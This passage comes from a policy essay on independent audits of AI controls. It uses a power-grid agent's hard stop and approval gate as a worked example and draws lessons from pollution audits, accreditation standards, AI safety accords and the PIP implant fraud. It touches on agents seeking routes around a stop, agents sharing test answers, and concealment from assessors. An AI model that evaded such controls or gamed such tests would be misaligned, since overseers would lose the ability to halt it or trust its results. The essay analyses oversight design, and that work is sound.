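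Factories that reported paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile factory. Many auditors evidently didn't take all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement for two years. The study covered 473 factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw placed 233 of them under new rules and left 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

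- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per factory in the first year.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter of auditors to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

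Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For particulates, an air pollutant, they reported 93% of factories as compliant, but 59% exceeded the limit in the repeat measurements. The new rules reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the factories that polluted most.

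Duflo and colleagues found that audit firms working under both sets of rules at once reported higher pollution under the new rules. The improvement therefore didn't come just from hiring more honest firms, and an Annex that vetted assessors only for good character would miss much of the problem.

The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. They give reasons to think the changes depended on one another. Repeat measurements provide a weak incentive if a reputation for leniency still wins clients. A higher fee without repeat measurements leaves room for side payments from the factory, and random assignment does little good if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. Non-experimental evidence also suggests that paying for accuracy had a separate benefit in the second year. But the experiment is not evidence that a standard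 with only the flat fee, for example, would work.

Repeat checks would suit some AI controls better than others. A second assessor can send the same test commands to an approval gate and compare the results, but a judgement about goal drift is much harder to check this way. If repeat checks cover a random 20% of criteria, an assessor who falsely passes five criteria has about a 67% chance of having at least one of them checked (1 − 0.8^5).

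The provider would also have to keep the audited version of its model available for repeat checks, because an update could replace it before the check takes place. In Gujarat, the median repeat check took place ten days after the audit. If a provider updates its model every 30 days, the version will have changed by then about a third of the time.

The factories also had a reason to fear an accurate report. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had the water or electricity cut off at least once at about a tenth of the factories that later submitted audits. If AI assessors' clients face no comparable penalty, better incentives might make the assessors more honest without making the clients any safer.

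### Accreditation and the choice of body

Gujarat's auditors had certificates, so approval by an authority doesn't guarantee honest reports. Accreditation is more useful as evidence of competence. The relevant standards are the ISO/IEC 17000 family, and ISO/IEC 17000 defines their vocabulary. There, an assessment is third-party if the assessor is independent of the supplier of the thing being assessed and has no interest in it as a user. ISO/IEC 17011 covers accreditation bodies, and other standards in the family cover the kinds of assessor they accredit.

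| Body | Standard | What it does | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certifier | ISO/IEC 17021-1 | Judges how an organisation runs its processes | Checks that the utility reviews its AI risks and follows up on incidents |
| Testing laboratory | ISO/IEC 17025 | Applies a defined method and reports the result | Runs 30,000 automatic trials of the approval gate |
| Inspection body | ISO/IEC 17020 | Examines a particular item or installation, using professional judgement where necessary | Looks for routes around the gate and observes an unannounced drill |

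ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, is the newest standard for AI assessors (ISO, 2025). It adds requirements to ISO/IEC 17021-1 for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025) links its specific competence criteria for certifiers' staff to the newness of the market. Accreditation bodies can use the standard as criteria for their own decisions.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies only to the certification of management systems. A firm accredited under it has shown that it can judge how the utility manages AI, but not that it can find a forgotten connection to a breaker. Customers could easily miss the difference if firms accredited for either kind of work advertise themselves as "accredited". The Annex should require each report to state which standard the assessor is accredited under and which activities the accreditation covers.

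Testing a live control is mainly a job for an inspection body. Each utility connects its agents to the grid somewhat differently, so someone has to examine the actual installation and decide where to look. Similarly, a laboratory can measure the strength of a type of lift cable, but someone still has to visit the building and check that its lift stops when it should. The inspector could rely on a laboratory for the automatic trials, which follow a fixed method that another laboratory could repeat.

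This division of work doesn't match the current assurance programme well, because Level 2 of STAR for AI relies on certifiers and SOC 2 auditors. The Cloud Security Alliance would have to admit laboratories and inspection bodies, or have the existing assessors subcontract the tests to them. A laboratory would also need a written method before anyone could accredit it to run a particular test, so the lack of test protocols in the Annex would delay accreditation.

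### The White House accord

The American government has encouraged AI companies to hire outside assessors without settling who qualifies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces the wording of its four layers of controls and audits:

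1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls must also ensure that models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff ensure that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
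3. **An outside assessor.** An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the outside assessor.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

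The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, each company agreed to a deadline of 31 December 2026 for forming its internal team, hiring an external auditor and announcing how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees meet by then to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

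The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may have to agree to a fee and a scope without knowing what it will assess the controls against. Under the PCAOB's attestation rules, an auditor would first need suitable criteria. The companies could also write standards that they already meet.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the company's monitoring works, but the December statement can be read as having the auditor "monitor model safety". An auditor who did the monitoring would have to assess their own work.

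Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises the accord for not defining who may conduct the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. One might hire a firm that helped design its controls, agree a narrow scope and receive a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before the work begins, and independent review of assessors' work.

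Desai runs Schellman, an audit firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from rules that favour accredited firms. The proposed remedies therefore need closer scrutiny, but the omission is real, and nothing in the four layers fills it. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary also from the industry, adds that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut. The prices in Gujarat show what undercutting can do, though auditors also have an interest in higher fees.

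### The EU's rules on outside evaluators

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is much more specific. It defines an "independent external" evaluator as a person or organisation with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. The evaluator must also be free from the company's control when reaching conclusions, with contractual safeguards and suitable policies on conflicts of interest.

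| | White House accord | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Voluntary, with no new legal duties | An optional way to comply with the AI Act |
| Subject | The company's controls, monitoring and detection | The model's systemic risks, including how well its safeguards resist attack |
| Independence | Not defined | Defined by dependence and control |
| Competence | Not defined | Expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models |
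| Access | Not specified in the four layers | Adequate access, including to the least protected version where appropriate |
| Time | No date for finishing | At least 20 business days for most evaluations |

The Code also bars companies from storing or analysing the inputs and outputs of an evaluator's test runs without express permission, because a company could use them to learn the questions and prepare its next model. In return, evaluators must have proper information security and agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to see.

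A company can go without an outside evaluator in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model that already counts as a safe reference. This depends partly on benchmark scores, and the company makes the initial judgement itself. The second is when the company searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This second exemption is understandable when there are few qualified evaluators, but a company might easily fail to appoint one if it offered a low fee or an unreasonable contract. The search should count only if the company publishes the terms it offered.

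The definition of independence covers ownership well but payment less well, because it excludes financial dependence without specifying how large a fee creates it. The company still chooses the evaluator, and an evaluator that is free to reach its own conclusions may not be free to publish them. Under the Code, companies publish summaries of their own reports where necessary, with sensitive material removed.

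Companies can meet the AI Act's requirements without following the Code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's enforcement would begin on 2 August 2026. That makes the Code harder to ignore than the accord, but it applies to providers of general-purpose models, so a utility that connects such a model to the power grid has no duty under the Code to let anyone test its approval gate.

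### AIUC-1 as a working arrangement

Assessors are already using AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), launched in 2025. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and accredits the auditors. It also sells insurance for certified agents. The client chooses an accredited auditor, which collects evidence and writes the report. The first accredited auditor was Desai's firm, Schellman (2026), which announced its accreditation in February 2026.

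The strongest feature of this arrangement is that the auditor, whom the client chooses, doesn't run the technical tests. An auditor who wanted to please the client could interpret the documents generously but could not fake a good result on adversarial attacks. Schellman describes thousands of test scenarios based on real incidents, with new tests every quarter. A single company that sees both the test results and the insurance claims could also learn which tests predict losses and use that to improve the standard.

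AIUC's founders argue that insurance keeps them honest because they would lose money if a certified agent caused damage. This is plausible for ordinary losses, such as an agent issuing refunds it shouldn't, but much less so for catastrophes. If a policy pays at most $10 million and a certified agent causes $2 billion in damage, the insurer bears 0.5% of the loss. If 500 certified agents failed together because they used the same model, the claims could reach $5 billion, probably more than a start-up could pay. An insurer loses nothing more once it is bankrupt, so it has too little incentive to prevent the largest disasters.

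The security executive Lenny Zeltser sets out the case against the arrangement in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. Zeltser considers the credit rating industry the closest precedent, because companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Zeltser also cites Zack Korman's argument that combining so many roles in one company creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC earns more if more agents pass, and no outside body accredits its auditors, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers can get accreditation from an organisation that didn't write the standard.

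The client also has a lot of control over the scope. AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the client decides which agent to submit, with which tools and data. A utility could get its customer-service agent certified and leave out the one that opens breakers. Zeltser also warns that documents alone can satisfy some requirements in the Safety and Society domains. This would be a serious weakness in an assessment of catastrophic risk.

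AIUC could fix much of this without giving up its tests. An outside body could accredit the auditors, AIUC could assign them instead of letting clients choose, and another laboratory could repeat a random sample of the technical tests. AIUC could keep its insurance business, which gives it some reason to care about the results.

The Cloud Security Alliance, which helped develop AIUC-1, would have a smaller conflict of interest with the Annex. It would write the criteria, list the results in its registry and, under the April plan, train the assessors. Other firms would do the assessments, but strict enforcement could drive away the assessors and companies that make the registry valuable.

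The pilot assessments planned for 2027 would be a good place to try the Gujarat rules. The Alliance could assign assessors at random from a list of qualified firms, pay them a fixed fee from the project's grant, and have a second firm repeat one test in five. If each pilot cost $100,000 and the repeat tests cost as much as the originals, the repeats would add at most about $20,000 per pilot. Companies would reasonably object to an assessor who knew nothing about their industry or who also worked for a competitor. They could reject a firm for either reason before the draw, but not after learning which firm they had drawn.

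## What an assessment can conclude, and for how long

After testing the grid agent's controls, an assessor has to turn several hundred results into a conclusion that a customer can read in a minute. The conclusion should state how confident the assessor is, which system it covers and when it stops applying.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants who check something other than financial accounts can give either reasonable or limited assurance. ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, gives sample wording for both in its guide *Limited assurance vs reasonable assurance*. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner gathers enough evidence to state that "in our opinion" a claim is reasonably stated. For limited assurance, the practitioner runs fewer or different tests, or takes smaller samples, and reports only that "nothing came to our attention" to indicate that the claim is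 materially wrong.

An assessor who did very little work could truthfully write the second sentence. The international standard for this work, reproduced in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), therefore requires a limited-assurance report to summarise the work done and to state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. For the grid's hard stop, reading the settings and interviewing two operators might support limited assurance, while several hundred trials could support reasonable assurance. Under the standard, the level of assurance in a limited engagement isn't ordinarily quantified. Where the Annex's tests do produce a number, such as an upper limit on the failure rate, the assessor should print it beside the phrase "substantially lower".

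The standard also allows conclusions at different levels of assurance on different parts of the same subject. This suits AI deployments well. An assessor might give reasonable assurance about a gate that counts breakers, but only limited assurance about how the agent behaves when the gate blocks a command.

### Qualified opinions and exceptions

An accountant can reach four kinds of conclusion. Applied to the grid, they would be:

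- **Unqualified**, or clean: the controls meet the criteria in all material respects.
- **Qualified**: the controls meet the criteria "except for" a stated problem, such as incomplete training records.
- **Adverse**: the problems are so serious and widespread that the controls do not meet the criteria.
- **Disclaimer**: the utility withheld so much evidence that the assessor can't reach a conclusion.

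If a hard stop is broken, an accountant following this scheme might decide that the problem isn't widespread, because it affects only one control among perhaps forty, and issue a qualified opinion. Customers would then read a mostly favourable report about an agent that nobody can halt. The Annex should require an adverse conclusion when a control this important fails, and a disclaimer on that control when the assessor couldn't test it.

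An auditor can issue a clean opinion even when some tests fail. Linford & Co's *What Is an Unqualified Opinion Versus Other Report Opinions?* calls this "quite common", and Schellman tells clients that an exception doesn't automatically lead to a qualified opinion. This is reasonable when a bank's auditor finds one payment in sixty with a missing signature. But one failure in sixty trials of a hard stop raises the 95% upper limit on its failure rate from about 5% with no failures to nearly 8%, which could mean the stop no longer meets the criterion.

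### Maturity scores

Some schemes grade controls instead of passing or failing them. HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, scores each requirement in its two-year "r2" assessment on five maturity levels. According to Schellman, a written policy counts for 15% of the score, a procedure for 20%, implementation for 40%, measurement for 10% and management for 15%.

Unlike a bare "fail", a grade helps a company decide what to improve next. However, a utility that wrote a perfect policy and procedure for a hard stop but never built it would score 35%. HITRUST's two one-year assessments score only implementation, and the Annex should do the same for any control that has to work in an emergency.

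### The AI Assurance Levels

The terms "limited" and "reasonable" assurance don't specify how much the assessor was allowed to see. The AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale proposed in January 2026 for auditing companies that develop the most advanced models, tie the confidence of a conclusion to access and time.

AAL-1, or limited assurance, takes a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can query several versions of one system, switch its safety filters on and off, and read a limited set of internal documents. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal and glaring gaps in the safeguards, but they rely on the company's statements for much of the rest.

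An audit at AAL-2, or moderate assurance, takes months at least. The auditors read unredacted safety cases, interview staff in several departments, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they are testing is the one customers use. This should reveal carelessness and selective reporting. It may not reveal fraud, because the auditors still assume that the company isn't deceiving them.

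At AAL-3 (high assurance), the lead auditor stays for several years, has access to the inner workings of every model, and can examine any decision. Someone other than the company must fund the audit. Auditors at this level could expect to detect most concealment, but not a sophisticated deception that had corrupted their monitoring equipment.

AAL-4, or very high assurance, is continuous and accounts for the possibility that a company with ample resources may be trying to cheat. It involves several independently selected teams, unannounced inspections and hardware that can prove what it has run. It aims to provide enough confidence to verify an agreement between countries such as the United States and China.

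Only AAL-1 was achievable when the scale appeared, and pilots had already taken place. Under the proposal's forecast, AAL-2 would become possible by mid-2026 if companies invested in secure access and auditors standardised their methods. AAL-3 looked very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time, but with heavy investment AAL-3 could be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027. Costs were very roughly estimated at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The proposal recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

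The target date for AAL-2 has passed. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard yet existed for a rigorous AI audit, so at least the standard methods were still missing.

The scale rates confidence in a whole company, but the Annex needs ratings for particular controls. With a month and full access to the breakers, an assessor could become highly confident that a hard stop works without ever seeing the model's weights. In the same month, the assessor could reach little more than AAL-1 confidence in the model. The Annex should therefore assign a level to each conclusion and, like the scale, list what each level cannot detect. For example, even a strong conclusion about the stop may depend on the assumption that nobody tampered with the breakers' logs.

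### Averages and controls that must pass

Suppose an assessor scores six controls at two utilities from 0 to 100. All the scores are invented.

| Control | Utility A | Utility B |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and duties | 100 | 65 |
| Staff training | 100 | 60 |
| Logs | 95 | 75 |
| Recovery plan | 95 | 75 |
| Approval gate | 90 | 85 |
| Hard stop | 20 | 90 |
| **Average** | **83** | **75** |
| Rule 1: average of at least 80 | Pass | Fail |
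| Rule 2: average of at least 70, and at least 80 for both the gate and the stop | Fail | Pass |

At Utility A, the agent keeps sending commands for four minutes after an operator presses the stop button. The region can lose power in about 40 seconds, so even well-trained staff with excellent policies could not prevent a blackout. Utility B has untidy paperwork, but its stop button works, so the second rule gives the better answer.

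Giving the stop more weight helps only a little. In a catalogue of forty controls, a utility that scores 20 on the stop and 95 on every other control averages 93. Counting the stop three times lowers the average only to 90.

Averaging across sites causes the same problem. In an example from HITRUST's scoring guide, two data centres have separate procedures for maintaining fire extinguishers, one scoring 75% and the other 0%. The average is 37.5%, which is rated "Partially Compliant". If a utility had two control rooms, each with its own hard stop for its own half of the region, an average would describe neither half, so the lower score should count. But where two controls guard the same link in the chain of events leading to a blackout, a good interlock can make up for a poor approval step. The rule for combining scores therefore has to reflect where each control sits in that chain.

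The American defence department's Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, which checks how contractors protect government information, combines a minimum score with controls that must pass. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements*, a contractor can receive conditional Level 2 status if it reaches the minimum score and only certain requirements remain unmet. According to Compass IT Compliance's *Plan of Action and Milestones (POA&M)*, the rule names six requirements that a contractor can never postpone, even though each is worth only one point. Conditional status lasts at most 180 days (Federal Register, 2025), and a plan to fix a requirement doesn't change its "NOT MET" result.

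For the hard stop, 180 days would be too long. On the earlier figures, the agent acts on a dangerously false reading once in five years, so it has about a 9% chance of doing so in those 180 days. The utility should remove the agent's access to the breakers until the stop passes.

Rules of this kind can also become too strict. If a well-run utility has a 95% chance of passing each of ten essential controls, and the results are independent, it has only a 60% chance of passing all ten. The list should therefore be limited to the few controls whose failure would raise the risk most.

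Illinois has left this question to its auditors. In July 2026 it became the first American state to require third-party audits of AI models, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers, from 2028, to hire an auditor every year to report whether they have "substantially complied" with the law's requirements for their safety frameworks. A company with one broken safeguard might well meet that standard, but the auditor must also describe any material deviations, so a careful reader could still find the problem.

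### When a conclusion expires

An assurance report covers events up to its date. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners must respond if they later learn of a fact that might have changed the report, but they have no duty to look for one. A certificate with a fixed term extends the conclusion into the future on the assumption that little will change. HITRUST's certificate for the security of AI systems, for example, is valid for one or two years, depending on the assessment it accompanies.

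Suppose the grid agent's provider replaces the model every 13 weeks. The assessor starts work on the day a new model arrives, finishes six weeks later and issues a one-year certificate. The tested model stays in use for seven of the certificate's 52 weeks, or about 13% of its term. If the assessor starts halfway through the model's life instead, the provider replaces the model within days after the certificate is issued.

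A 13-week certificate would solve this, but it would also make the utility pay to repeat tests whose results a new model doesn't affect. It is better to give each result its own expiry conditions.

| Change | Results that lapse | Results that still hold |
|---|---|---|
| New model | How the agent behaves during a stop; how well operators spot its errors | Speed of a stop that shares nothing with the agent |
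| New tool or connection | The search for routes around the gate and the stop | Trials of the stop on existing connections |
| Wider permissions | The time limit for the stop, since more breakers can open sooner | Measured speed of the stop |
| Change to the stop | All trials of the stop | Trials of the approval gate |

Suppose a full assessment costs $100,000 and the tests that depend on the model account for a quarter of that cost. One full assessment and three partial retests a year would cost $175,000, compared with $400,000 for four full assessments.

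Somebody also has to notice the change. Any difference in the model's version number, list of tools or permissions file could start the deadline for a retest. This rule would leave less room for argument than the phrase "significant changes" in the Cloud Security Alliance's audit guidelines. If the provider runs the model on its own servers, the utility can't inspect the files, but it could send the model the same questions each day and check whether the pattern of answers changes. This would probably detect a replacement, but perhaps not a small adjustment.

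Strict triggers could lead companies to put off security fixes to keep their certificates. An urgent fix should never have to wait for an assessor, so the Annex could let the old result stand provisionally for, say, 14 days after a change, if the company reports the change at once and the retest takes place within that time.

Continuous evidence shortens the delay further. If a change caused the stop to fail one time in five, a nightly automatic trial would have an 89% chance of recording at least one failure within ten nights, whereas the next yearly assessment might be months away. Missing results also need a rule, because otherwise a company could switch off the trials when they started to fail. For example, the Alliance's registry could mark a result as suspended after three nights without data. Automatic trials do not renew the results of drills, which depend on people.

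### A complete assessment sheet

The sheet below applies these rules to the grid agent's hard stop. All the entries are invented, and the criterion is a shortened version of the one developed earlier.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | The live grid agent, any agents it creates, and the model installed on 1 February 2027 |
| Objective | Staff can halt the agents before they black out the region |
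| Criterion | In every trial, no command from the agents reaches a breaker more than ten seconds after the button press, and operators can then work a test breaker by hand. The stop shares no server, account or network link with the agents |
| Evidence | Breaker logs that the assessor exports directly; live access lists; the stop's complete change history; a record of every trial, including abandoned ones |
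| Procedure | Inspect the stop's connections. Send harmless commands to a test breaker from the agent's account, then trigger the stop. Have operators press the button in unannounced drills. In an isolated copy, stop the real agent during simulated emergencies and look for attempts to use another route |
| Sample | 300 automatic trials over 30 nights; 12 drills across all shifts, including one at the maximum command rate and one with the main network link down; 40 runs in the copy |
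| Result | First series, February: failed. With the main link down, commands continued for 19 seconds, because the stop and the agent shared a switch that the network diagram omitted. The utility installed a separate switch. Second series, March and April: all 300 trials and 12 drills passed, the slowest in 8.1 seconds. The agent tried no other route in the 40 runs |
| Exceptions | A storm ended one drill. The log shows that the warning came first, and the repeat passed. No drill took place with less than 10% spare generating capacity |
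| Verdict | The stop: criterion met, with reasonable assurance. The agent's behaviour during a stop: nothing found, with limited assurance |
| Expiry | The stop: 30 April 2028, or at once if anyone changes the stop or its connections, or if a nightly trial fails. The agent's behaviour: when the provider replaces the model, subject to the 14-day rule |

The two verdicts differ because the sample sizes differ. By the earlier formula, 300 clean trials put the upper limit on the mechanism's failure rate at about 1%, but 40 clean runs put the upper limit on the chance that the agent tries another route at about 7%. Twelve drills put the upper limit on the combined failure rate of the operators and the mechanism at 22%, so the sheet doesn't include a claim that staff will succeed 99% of the time. It also doesn't cover how long staff take to notice that something is wrong.

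An average over the first series would have hidden one slow stop among several hundred good ones. The February failure stays on the sheet because it shows that the utility's network diagram was wrong, and other controls may rely on that diagram.

If the assessor signs the sheet on 30 April and the next model arrives on 3 May, the verdict on the agent's behaviour lasts three days. The assessor then has until 17 May to repeat the 40 runs. The other verdict remains valid unless the new model comes with new connections or permissions.

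### What the public report must contain

Under ISAE 3000, a report must identify the level of assurance, the criteria, any significant limitations and the work behind the conclusion. The Illinois law also requires the audit's methodology, the kinds of information the auditor reviewed, the people involved and their conflicts of interest. For a live AI system, customers also need to know the exact deployment and model version, the test dates, every failure of an essential control (including those since repaired), and the events that would make each verdict invalid.

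An assessment report should list its exclusions beside the verdict, with the reason for each, and anything the assessor asked to test but could not. HITRUST's AI certificate, for example, covers up to 44 requirements and 13 security threats, and HITRUST openly says that it excludes privacy, ethics and transparency. But a customer who saw only the badge on a supplier's website could easily assume that the certificate covered everything.

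A utility has good reason to withhold some details, including the identity of particular breakers, the routes through its network, test commands the assessor may reuse, the dates of future drills and the method behind any bypass that still works. The public version of the sheet could report that the stop failed once with a communications fault and passed after a repair, without mentioning the switch.

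Who decides what to redact is harder to settle. In Illinois, the developer makes the redactions it considers necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and publishes the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it, as far as those concerns permit. DLA Piper found no provision that explicitly lets a state body see the unredacted report. If a developer redacted a failed test as a trade secret, its auditor might be the only outsider who knew.

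Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a somewhat narrower right in September 2026. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies and publish their findings. Anthropic could redact material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary, but could not redact a finding just because it was unfavourable. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that a company that starts by reserving such a right has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, expects redaction to be a political and commercial question rather than a technical one.

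Chiodo's objection goes too far for a power grid, because publishing a working bypass would be dangerous, but it is a good argument for taking the final decision on redactions away from the company. The utility could propose redactions, and the assessor could accept or refuse them. The verdicts, scope, exclusions and number of failures would always be public. The assessor would also sign a statement that the public version gives a fair impression of the full one, and a regulator would receive both versions.

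The verdict alone can help an attacker if it reveals that a region depends on a stop that doesn't work. In that case, the utility should remove the agent's access to the breakers before publication rather than ask the assessor to delay the report.

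## Whether passing an assessment lowers catastrophic risk

A verdict of "criterion met" describes the grid agent's hard stop, not the chance of a blackout. The argument that passing an assessment lowers catastrophic risk has five premises:

1. Catastrophes happen through the failure of controls that someone can identify in advance.
2. Assessors can test those controls.
3. The test results predict how the controls will perform under real stress.
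4. Assessment changes what organisations do.
5. The organisations that undergo assessment are the ones that carry the risk.

Assessment can lower risk even if each of these conditions holds only partly, but the shortfalls multiply. Nobody has good estimates of the real figures, so the ones in this example are invented. Suppose 70% of the risk depends on identifiable controls and assessors can test 80% of those. Suppose also that the tests catch 70% of the weaknesses that would matter in an emergency, organisations repair 75% of what the tests catch, and the assessed organisations carry 60% of the risk. Assessment then removes about 18% of the total risk (0.7 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.75 × 0.6).

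### Failures that nobody listed

Assessors check controls against scenarios that someone has thought of, which may not include the worst failure. Before 2026, for example, few people would have planned for agents sharing test answers on a little-known German wiki.

Some controls, however, limit harm whatever its cause. The grid agent does most of its damage by opening breakers, so the interlock limits the harm from a bad sensor, a hacker or a motive nobody has imagined. Designers don't need to foresee every route to a disaster if all the routes pass through a few points they can guard, such as breakers, payment systems or suppliers of dangerous chemicals. But they can still miss a point. An agent that also managed household heating could overload the grid by switching on a million water heaters at once. The objection is more serious for a chatbot that explains how to make a weapon, because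 it does its harm through ordinary text, which is much harder to guard.

### Promises too vague to test

Assessors can test an approval gate but not an agent's goals, and companies may neglect whatever assessors can't check. AI developers' own safety plans often make this worse, because they contain few commitments that an assessor could show had been broken. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the plans that twelve developers published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

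Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score among the twelve companies on each criterion would have scored 51%.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for matching the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
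| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

No developer scored above 10% for a commitment to look for unknown kinds of risk, and all scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so an assessor would struggle to show that a company had broken its commitments.

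The scores measure written commitments, not whether any control works. Stelling and colleagues tested no safeguards and examined no internal practices. A developer would get no credit for an excellent hard stop that its framework doesn't mention, and could score well by promising tests it never runs. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without a model card, although its framework commits it to sharing evaluation results. Developers also get credit for having a threshold even if it is far too high. Anthropic's 34% and Cohere's 8% therefore don't mean that Anthropic's models are four times as safe. The ranking also depends on what the scorers count. Meta came one point ahead of Google DeepMind here but far behind it on AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than frameworks.

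A standard can partly solve the problem of vague promises by setting its own criteria, as in the rewritten statement on halting the grid agent. Judging by the 75% for governance, some of the vagueness also seems to be a choice, since other developers have already made firmer commitments.

### A certificate that missed a fraud

Test results predict little if a company shows the assessor something other than what it sells. PIP, a French manufacturer of breast implants, did this for more than seven years. EU rules required an outside body to assess its quality system, and PIP appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits between 1998 and 2008 but never inspected PIP's business records or had anyone inspect the implants.

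From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. According to the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, an auditor could easily have noticed, because in 2004 PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. The ruling also says the auditors checked the purchasing department in that period, so they may have had access to the evidence. French inspectors exposed the fraud in a two-day visit in March 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* puts worldwide sales at nearly a million implants and the number of victims at 400,000.

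In *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal*, the certifier TÜV Rheinland maintains that it acted diligently and that the rules did not require it to track down fraud. The EU court agreed that certifiers had no general duty to make unannounced visits, but held that they had to act on evidence that a product might not comply. The French court considered the missing gel such evidence.

The PIP case alone can't show how often certification fails. But the way certification failed there has little to do with how common the harm is, so the lesson applies well to disasters that have never occurred. Assessors who read procedures and announce their visits can miss a concealed change to an AI model as easily as a change of implant gel. They may also get less warning, because a hidden flaw in an AI agent might cause no visible trouble until the disaster, whereas PIP's implants ruptured unusually often.

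The PIP breast implant case is stronger evidence against weak assessment than against testing, because TÜV Rheinland hardly tested anything. Comparing PIP's gel purchases with the number of implants it made is much like comparing the approval gate's log with the breakers' logs.

### Whether assessment changes behaviour

The best evidence that outside checks change what organisations do comes from workplace safety. Between 1996 and 2006, California's regulator randomly chose some employers in dangerous industries for inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these employers with 409 similar ones. After inspection, injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The 95% confidence intervals include reductions as small as about 2%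 for injuries and 8% for their cost.

The regulator chose employers for inspection at random, but the researchers didn't know which other employers had been in the draw, so they had to pick the comparison group themselves. The Department of Labor therefore rates the causal evidence as moderate rather than high in its review, which has the same title as the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*.

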